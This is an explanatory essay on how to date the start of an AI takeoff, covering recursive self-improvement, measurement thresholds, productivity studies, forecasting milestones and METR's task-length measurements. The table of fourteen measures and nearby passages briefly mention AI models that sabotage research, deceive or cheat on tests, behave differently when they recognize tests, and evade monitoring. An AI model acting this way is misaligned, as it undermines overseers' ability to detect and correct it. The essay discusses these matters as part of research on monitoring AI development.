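# Defining the start of an AI takeoff: observable thresholds, and what each one measures

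## What a takeoff is and why its start needs a definition

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI's contribution to AI research accelerates AI progress well beyond its earlier rate. AI systems help people build better AI systems, which then help more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they use the term for everything from a programmer with an AI assistant to an AI system that designs its successor with no human involved. As of late 2026, hardly anyone disputes that the assisted form exists, but people disagree about whether a takeoff has begun. Much of that disagreement is about what counts as the beginning.

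### What AI research consists of

AI research here means all the research and development that goes into building better AI systems, including engineering and experiments. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which are set by training. A program feeds the model text or other data, or gives it problems and grades its attempts, and adjusts the numbers a little each time so that the model does better. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months, so no company can try every idea at full size.

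Researchers therefore test ideas on small models first. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if the harder problems came later in training. She writes code that reorders the data, trains two small models that differ only in the order of their data, and compares them. If the gain looks real, she repeats the comparison with larger models, where many ideas fail. Ideas that still work go into the next big training run.

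*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in July 2025, divides AI research and development between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

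AI has so far helped most with the engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by spring 2026 the company's Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but were still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

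Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. An AI that codes ten times as fast would cut the coding to half a week and the project to five and a half weeks, so the project would go less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would leave five weeks of waiting. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already seen it happen, as human review became a new bottleneck when Claude produced more code.

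### From Good's explosion to today's takeoff

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, which could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument implies that a takeoff starts when the first such machine arrives. This is very late, since it leaves out everything that weaker AI might do for AI research beforehand.

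Vernor Vinge called the event the Singularity and described it in an essay as a point where "our old models must be discarded". The argument over its speed came later. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the likelihood of a "hard AI takeoff", also known as FOOM, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, which took decades and didn't happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky expected a much faster takeoff, lasting anywhere from hours to a few years depending on "what point you measured from", in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The choice of starting point could therefore change the estimate by a factor of several thousand.

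The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, fixed the two ends. He started the clock when a machine reaches human level and stopped it at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three durations: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, decades or centuries for a slow one. It also gives his equation:

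Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first humans supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom named "crossover", the system itself supplies most of it. A smarter system then contributes more effort, so it improves faster unless recalcitrance rises to match. Bostrom's account therefore has two candidate starting points, human level and crossover, which may be far apart. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, was unpersuaded by the whole picture because he could not see how one project would improve itself so much faster than the rest of the world, which is also innovating as hard as it can.

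In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that AI that is only mediocre at improving itself will arrive before AI that excels at it, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Mediocre systems can already speed up research. Once people accepted this, human-level AI was no longer the obvious starting point for a takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a community reference page, still describes takeoff as running from "a certain threshold of capability" to superintelligence. It notes that people often mean human level, but it does not fix the threshold.

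### When it starts, how fast it goes, when it ends

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the same forum, points out that the older terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff conflate how smoothly AI progresses with how soon powerful AI arrives. If AI contributes to AI research early and steadily, progress is smooth, and powerful AI may arrive sooner because of the early help. The post favors the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

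The choice of start date also changes how fast a takeoff appears to be. Suppose AI first noticeably speeds up AI research in January of year 1, takes over most of the research in January of year 4, and reaches superintelligence that June. The takeoff lasts almost three and a half years if it starts with the first speedup, but only five months if it starts when AI takes over most of the research. By LessWrong's definitions, the first is a soft takeoff and the second a hard one, even though the events are the same.

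Once a takeoff starts, it could run on to superintelligence, or it could stall after a burst of rapid progress because further improvements become too hard to find. People who focus on the consequences have several endpoints in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, listed some in November 2026: when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when AIs are visibly in charge. A forecast of "takeoff in 2027" could refer to any of these, or to the start of the process that leads to them.

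### The causal chain

Several steps separate a more capable model from a transformed world, and each proposed threshold for the start of takeoff falls at one of them.

1. What AI can do: the tasks that a model completes when somebody tests it.
2. How much research it does: the share of the code, experiments and decisions in AI research that comes from AI.
3. How much more people produce: the output of a researcher or team with AI, compared with their output without it. Researchers call this ratio uplift.
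4. How fast capabilities improve: the pace of progress, compared with the pace in some earlier period.
5. Whether the loop sustains itself: whether each improvement brings the next one sooner even if human effort and computing power stay fixed.
6. What changes in the economy: output, employment and growth outside the AI companies.

The fourth step feeds back into the first, so the chain is a loop. But any step can advance without the next one advancing. A model may pass tests on work that no company yet trusts it to do. AI may write most of a company's code while the company's researchers still wait for experiments to finish. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which human researchers keep finding that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. They also describe a "fizzle", in which automation keeps increasing but the extra research yields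 too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off.

The last step has its own delays, because AI that excels at AI research may still need data from hospitals or factories before it is much use there. The workshop's participants disagreed about how much data it would need, and some thought that skill at AI research would carry over to other fields almost automatically. Anthropic expects that many things would go no faster even if AI research were fully automated, since finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI.

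Factors outside the chain can also affect individual steps. If a company buys twice as many chips, its models may improve faster without any help from AI. And if AI progress stopped tomorrow, the spread of existing models would still change the economy. A change at the fourth or sixth step is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff until someone traces it to AI's work on AI.

Evidence from the early steps does not settle what will happen at the later ones. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could both explain the same data. The first group thinks each newly automated task brings the next one closer. The second group thinks the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only brings the plateau sooner.

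### Levels, rates and changes in a rate

A takeoff is an acceleration of AI progress, and acceleration is harder to observe than either capability or progress. Suppose two companies' best models are scored on the same scale at the end of each year.

| End of year | A's score | A's gain | Change in A's gain | B's score | B's gain | Change in B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | 150 | | |
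| 1 | 110 | 10 | | 160 | 10 | |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 0 | 170 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 140 | 20 | +10 | 180 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 180 | 40 | +20 | 190 | 10 | 0 |

The score is a level, the yearly gain is a rate, and the last column for each company gives the change in that rate. Company B has the better model every year, but nothing like a takeoff is happening there, whereas Company A's progress is accelerating. Someone watching only for a score of 150 would have flagged B immediately and A in year 4.

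Measuring a level takes one score, a rate takes two, and a change in a rate takes three, and the errors add up. If each score could be 3 points off in either direction, a yearly gain could be 6 points off. The change in the gain could be 12 points off, because the calculation uses three scores and counts the middle one twice. Company A's change of +10 in year 3 could therefore be entirely error, but its +20 in year 4 is too large for that, so a cautious observer would confirm the acceleration a year after it started.

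Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Anthropic reported that the length of task that models can reliably complete had once doubled every seven months and was now doubling roughly every four. With a steady seven-month doubling, tasks grow from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Each doubling adds more hours than the last, but researchers who work with doubling times would call this steady progress, at a little over threefold a year. On their scale, the shift to a four-month doubling, or eightfold a year, is a change in the rate. We can't tell from the doubling times alone whether AI caused that change.

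Some rates, such as how often companies release models, are poor measures of progress. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* pointed out that OpenAI had gone from one release of its Codex coding model to a much more powerful one in under two months, where gaps of six months or a year had been frequent. But companies choose when to release, and they can split the same progress into more releases.

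### Why a gradual process still needs a start date

Technologies commonly help to improve themselves. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example that if Google made finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its own staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its work time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, makes the same point about iron tools and railroads in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). He calls this "weak recursion" and reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. He sees ample evidence of the weak kind in AI and almost none of the strong kind. The help a technology gives can fall anywhere on a continuous range between the two, and no point on that range is a natural start for a takeoff.

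So people place the start differently. In February 2026, the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* said that the intelligence explosion had begun, on the grounds that AI was meaningfully accelerating its own development. The essay it was recommending, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, was more cautious. It called the automation of AI research unlikely to happen in one recognizable event, and in some sense already underway. That July, as Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the singularity had already started. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Altman himself did not believe it, and Bostrom said that self-improvement was only just beginning. They disagree partly about what AI can do, but much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on that, because Altman, Russell and Bostrom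 had not said what observation would count as a start.

Mowshowitz writes that recursive self-improvement has no fixed moment of beginning, no "8:52am on a Tuesday", but that it is still useful to speak of a point where it has "clearly begun in earnest". He means a point at which humans are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and people should expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. This is a good description, but it has two problems as a test. It combines the second, fourth and fifth steps of the chain, which may not happen together, and its last condition is a prediction, so two people could agree on everything that had happened so far and still disagree about whether the point had passed.

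A line across a gradual process can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful, as the legal age of adulthood is. Forecasters need such a line to find out who was right. After METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can take over all of AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. We can check that forecast against events because the milestone has a description. Lifland also worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, but in the replies that Mowshowitz collected, people immediately began discussing what "control" meant. One OpenAI employee observed that some people used such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

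Companies and governments need a definition more urgently, because a promise to act "when takeoff starts" binds nobody until someone defines the start. Anthropic likewise argues that a coordinated pause in AI development is credible only if it specifies what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Historians and policy analysts will also want a date, if only to work out how much warning people had and whether a law or a pause came before or after the acceleration.

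The same start date may not suit every purpose. Forecasters can wait a year for better figures to resolve a question, and historians can wait longer, but a safety commitment that takes effect a year late may come after the events it was meant to prevent. The commitment also has to rely on evidence that outsiders can see or that companies agree to disclose. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them.

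## What makes a threshold good: relevance against ease of measurement

How well a threshold serves any of these purposes depends on five qualities:

- Relevance: how closely the measured quantity tracks what people care about, such as faster progress, weaker human oversight or economic change.
- Observability: whether people outside the AI companies can learn its value.
- Early warning: how much time remains after the crossing to prepare for what follows.
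- Precision: whether two people with the same data would agree that the crossing had happened.
- Resistance to gaming: how hard it is to move the number without moving the thing it stands for.

Observability is often the first quality to be sacrificed, because much of the best evidence stays inside the companies. When METR studied Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Outsiders can look at public code instead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations with AI projects, and reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes) by the end of the study period. But developers can use AI without leaving a trace, and the leading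 companies keep their most important code private.

Even a simple count can be imprecise. In the same repositories, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Estimates of the pace of progress are much less precise. According to a summary by Eli Lifland that Mowshowitz quotes, METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its historical rate but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold set at twice the historical rate.

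### Why the qualities conflict

Quantities near the start of the causal chain, such as test scores, are easy to measure. Companies test every new model, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests. But a high score is several steps away from faster progress.

Quantities near the end of the chain matter more, but they arrive late and have many causes besides AI. Economic output, for example, also responds to interest rates, wars and pandemics, and statisticians revise the figures for years. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might take over before economic growth accelerates at all. In that case, a growth threshold would give no warning of the takeover.

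Some relevant quantities have no agreed unit. Bostrom measured takeoff in ordinary time, but *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* mentions critics who would rather measure it by the work required to align AI systems (make them reliably pursue what people intend). Their measure is more relevant if the purpose is to know whether that work will be finished in time, but they concede that it is harder to apply.

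Ease of measurement also affects which kinds of work people measure. Benchmarks favor programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several such measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Much of AI research consists of such tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that there are still no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains.

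### Goodhart's law

A measure can also stop being a good one once people make it a target, a principle known as Goodhart's law. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) applies it to software companies that set goals for the number of pull requests. Normally a team that builds more features also submits more pull requests, so the count is a fair proxy for the work. If the company rewards the count, the team can split each pull request into three, which triples the count without adding any features.

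Companies could have an incentive either to cross a takeoff threshold or to stay below it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). If governments attach restrictions to a threshold, a company just below it has a reason to stay there, perhaps by having a person sign off on work that AI does alone.

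Crossing a threshold can also bring prestige. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, cautions that Anthropic was about to go public when METR's report appeared, and so had an interest in showing an acceleration. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic had also commissioned the report. METR's estimate could still be right. But a company can have reasons to exaggerate to investors and understate to regulators at the same time, so readers can't correct its figures by assuming a bias in one direction.

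Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. If customers choose models by a well-known benchmark, companies will train on similar tasks, and scores on that benchmark will rise faster than general ability.

### Fourteen measures of automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence that benchmarks do not supply, and gives several reasons to distrust them. Most existing benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. Real research has ambiguous goals, runs for longer and involves coordination across projects. Benchmarks usually test a model working alone, whereas companies use models alongside people. Scores depend on the test setup, models may have seen the answers in training, and good models soon reach the maximum score, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Even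 a perfect benchmark would show only what AI could do, not whether safety research was keeping up or how many of AI's mistakes got past human reviewers.

They propose fourteen measures, including better versions of the benchmarks themselves.

| Measure | What it records | Who could collect it | Stated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skill | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas | Companies and outside testers | Unlike real research; answers leak into training data; models reach the maximum |
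| Trials against people | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Companies and outside researchers, at some expense | Skill of participants varies; results depend on the tasks |
| Oversight drills | Share of deliberate sabotage that a company's monitoring catches | Companies | Doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies and outside testers | Models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently |
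| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | Companies; rougher estimates from existing data | Doesn't identify the cause; misses changes in the best attainable score |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI's help | Companies, with outsiders designing the questions | Subjective; people stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Staff may understate AI's part; ignores the quality of decisions |
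| Researchers' use of time | Hours on coding, experiments, checking AI's work and so on | Companies, with software from outsiders | Privacy; misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI's work with defects, by level of human checking | Companies, with much effort | People disagree on what a defect is; some go unnoticed |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Mistakes can resemble subversion; AI may evade detection |
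| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Companies; outsiders from public sources | Hiring also follows funding; may rise until automation is complete |
| Use of computing power | Split among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies; outsiders roughly; governments in confidence | Customer demand changes the split; companies categorize differently |
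| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Chip prices and bigger training runs also raise it |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

The capital share is easy to measure but can mislead. It is supposed to rise as AI takes over work from people, because spending moves from salaries to computing. A company that spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If chip prices rise by half and the company buys the same amount of computing, it now spends $90 million out of $130 million on computing, and its capital share rises to 69% even though AI is doing no more of the work.

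Chan and colleagues also rate how commercially sensitive each measure is. They rate skill tests and staff surveys as low, and the split of computing power and AI's role in high-stakes decisions as high. Outsiders are therefore most likely to see the figures that companies have least reason to hide, which are mostly the weaker evidence. The proposal for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry, is a response to this problem. Someone would still have to verify the companies' figures, and many of the measures record automation that has already happened, so the warning may come late.

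### Code changes, releases and downloads

Two studies of ordinary software development show how the choice of measure can change the conclusion. He et al. studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This difference-in-differences design keeps a company-wide change, such as a busy season, from being mistaken for an effect of AI. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

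Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' preferred estimate of AI's effect, which controls for changes that affected all developers in a given month, was a factor of 1.46. If the threshold is a doubling of output, the company crossed it by the raw count, but the estimated effect of AI was well below it.

The target gave developers an obvious incentive to inflate the count, but the researchers found few signs that they had. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. The gains began when each developer took up AI, with little change at the date of the announcement, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of them. But the count of merged pull requests did not capture a change in code review. The share of pull requests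 that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company reversed no larger a share of its changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though the researchers' measures could have missed slower damage.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work beyond lines of code to finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on which AI tools more than 100,000 developers used. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to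 agents that work unsupervised.

| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it | At least doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | Yes |
| Files changed | 3.9 | Yes |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 | Yes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | Yes |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | No |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 | No |

Coding activity, which the researchers measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. They then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had increased in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not increased in any.

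Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At zero the two are useless except in fixed proportions. The estimate is 0.25, which is low. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

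[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. With θ at 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount also raises it by 26%. This is a relative of Amdahl's law, and it means that a count taken early in the process can go on climbing long after the final output has stopped responding.

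The drawback of the later measures is that they have less data. For adopters of OpenAI's Codex agent, the analysis of commits covers 41,139 developers, but the analysis of releases covers only 3,033, because most developers had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted Codex.

Neither study measured AI research. The GitHub data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of an AI company's research code. GitHub releases are also a poor proxy for a research team's final output, which is a better model. But setting a threshold by a count from an early stage of the work is a danger in AI research too, because a company whose researchers write seventeen times as much code may be improving its models only slightly faster.

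### False alarms and missed starts

A threshold gives a false alarm if the measured number crosses it when no takeoff has started, and it misses the start if a takeoff is underway but the number hasn't crossed it yet.

A measure of automation can both give a false alarm and miss the start of a takeoff. Chan and colleagues describe a situation in which AI does almost all of AI research, but one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automation would then be high without any acceleration, and a threshold set at 90% would give a false alarm. When AI took over the last task, progress could speed up dramatically, but an observer waiting for a big jump in automation would miss the start, because the automated share would rise only from, say, 97% to 100%.

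Which error is worse depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. If a government halts large training runs because of a false alarm, the public waits longer for useful AI, and officials may take the next alarm less seriously. If it misses a real start, it may lose its chance to act. Call the cost of acting needlessly F, the cost of failing to act M, and the probability that a takeoff has started, given the evidence, p. Acting has the lower expected cost when

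p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If missing the start of a takeoff would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability that it has started passes 10%. People in that position should prefer an early, noisy threshold, such as a test of AI research skill, and accept the false alarms. If a false alarm would do nine times as much harm as a missed start, it makes sense to wait until the probability reaches 90%, which means people should wait for evidence of the acceleration itself.

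The harm from a false alarm, F, also depends on the response. If crossing the threshold only obliges companies to report more figures to a regulator, F is small and the threshold can be low. Halting training is expensive, so it calls for stronger evidence. A government could therefore use an early threshold for reporting and a later one for a halt.

### One indicator or several

Every measure has gaps, so it helps to use several. Chan and colleagues recommend doing so because one measure can help to interpret another. If a company uses more computing power for its own AI agents, the cause might be automation or simply growth, but growth should also raise the computing power that serves customers. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI's work are also increasing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise calls for a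 dashboard that combines AI's contribution to AI research with companies' own risk evaluations and figures on where agents do safety-relevant work. Several measures are also harder to game than one, since a company would have to change several numbers at once.

Anyone who uses several indicators must decide how to combine them. For example, five indicators might each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year without a takeoff and an 80% chance of detecting a real start within a year.

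| Rule for declaring a start | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real start |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five crosses | 41% | Over 99% |
| At least three cross | 1% | 94% |
| All five cross | Under 0.01% | 33% |

The middle rule looks excellent only because the calculation assumes that the indicators err independently. Real indicators share causes, so a large purchase of chips could raise benchmark scores, the capital share and internal AI use together. If all five indicators always erred together, combining them would be no more accurate than using one.

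Averaging is no safer, because the result depends on how the average is taken. Demirer and colleagues found six multiples, from lines of code to releases, whose ordinary average is 4.9. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very large number, is 3.1, and the smallest of the six is 1.3. If each stage depends on the others as heavily as they estimate, the smallest is the best guide to final output. The right weights depend on how the parts of the process fit together, and people who disagree about whether a takeoff has begun often disagree about that too. They could at least publish their weights before the data arrive, since anyone who picks weights afterward can choose ones that give the start date they already believed in.

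## What AI can do: capability milestones and task length

One way to date the start of a takeoff is to choose an ability and wait until some AI has it. Abilities are the first step in the causal chain, so this threshold comes early, but a takeoff may not follow.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most widely used milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Under its original definition, a company has a "superhuman coder" if 5% of its computing power is enough to run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, and if those agents finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The tasks cover every researcher's specialty but exclude choosing which experiments to run. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 agents, each doing in ten minutes what takes the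 best engineer five hours.

The group's later forecasting model uses a simpler coding milestone, the Automated Coder, and adds more advanced milestones beyond it. The definitions don't include test procedures, so the last column of the table shows what testing for each milestone would require.

| Milestone | Definition | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, on 5% of the company's computing power | A timed comparison on a broad sample of real coding tasks, plus the company's figures for staff and computing power |
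| Automated Coder | AI can do all of an AI company's coding and replace its whole coding staff | Human engineers stop coding and the company's coding work does not suffer |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | AI matches the best researchers at every part of the work, including the choice of experiments |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Comparisons with leading experts in many fields, such as law, medicine and engineering |

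A company is unlikely to run the decisive tests, such as forbidding its engineers to code for a month, even if it suspects that it has an Automated Coder. Observers would have to rely on indirect evidence, and they could argue for a long time about whether a few remaining human tasks were necessary or just habit. People can also disagree about how many failures "virtually all" allows in the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. That definition covers much more than AI research, so a takeoff could be well advanced before any AI met it.

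No public evidence shows that any company had reached even the Automated Coder milestone by late 2026. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), put its agents' success rate at 25% when they worked alone on code for running models and serving them to users. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people and less by working fully autonomously, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace had still roughly doubled, progress can accelerate substantially before any of these milestones is reached, and someone who waits for a Superhuman AI Researcher would date the start of takeoff too late.

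To estimate how close a milestone is, the AI Futures Project's model extrapolates from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### How METR measures task length

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

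METR first hires people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

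It then runs each model six times on each task. A program scores most of the results, and reviewers look for runs where the model cheated. This gives a success rate for each task, and the rates generally fall as tasks get longer.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a predicted chance of success. One way to write it is:

odds of success = (H / t)^b

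Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% time horizon. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they equal 1 when t = H. The number b sets how steeply success falls with task length. Suppose a model's H is four hours and its b is 1. On a one-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. On an eight-hour task its odds are 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

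The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

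People cannot simply hand a model all work shorter than its time horizon. Epoch AI pointed out that models with hour-long horizons had not taken over most hour-long work, and that people were still writing their own emails. METR's human testers are also new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour task in METR's suite may take that employee much less time.

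In the original results, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization.

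### What happens when models solve the hardest tasks

METR needed the new tasks because its old ones had become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since then, scores have clustered just below 93%, roughly the highest a model can get without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

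For the time horizon, saturation makes estimates less precise. METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but not how long. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 may therefore have passed a threshold of one 40-hour working week in February 2026, or it may not yet have reached one eight-hour working day.

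METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. The choice of statistical method also matters more for recent models. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves that March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. By May, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

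METR's task suite has never had many long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the original suite that take people between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place. METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

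The growth rate is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for the small number of people who had tried each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

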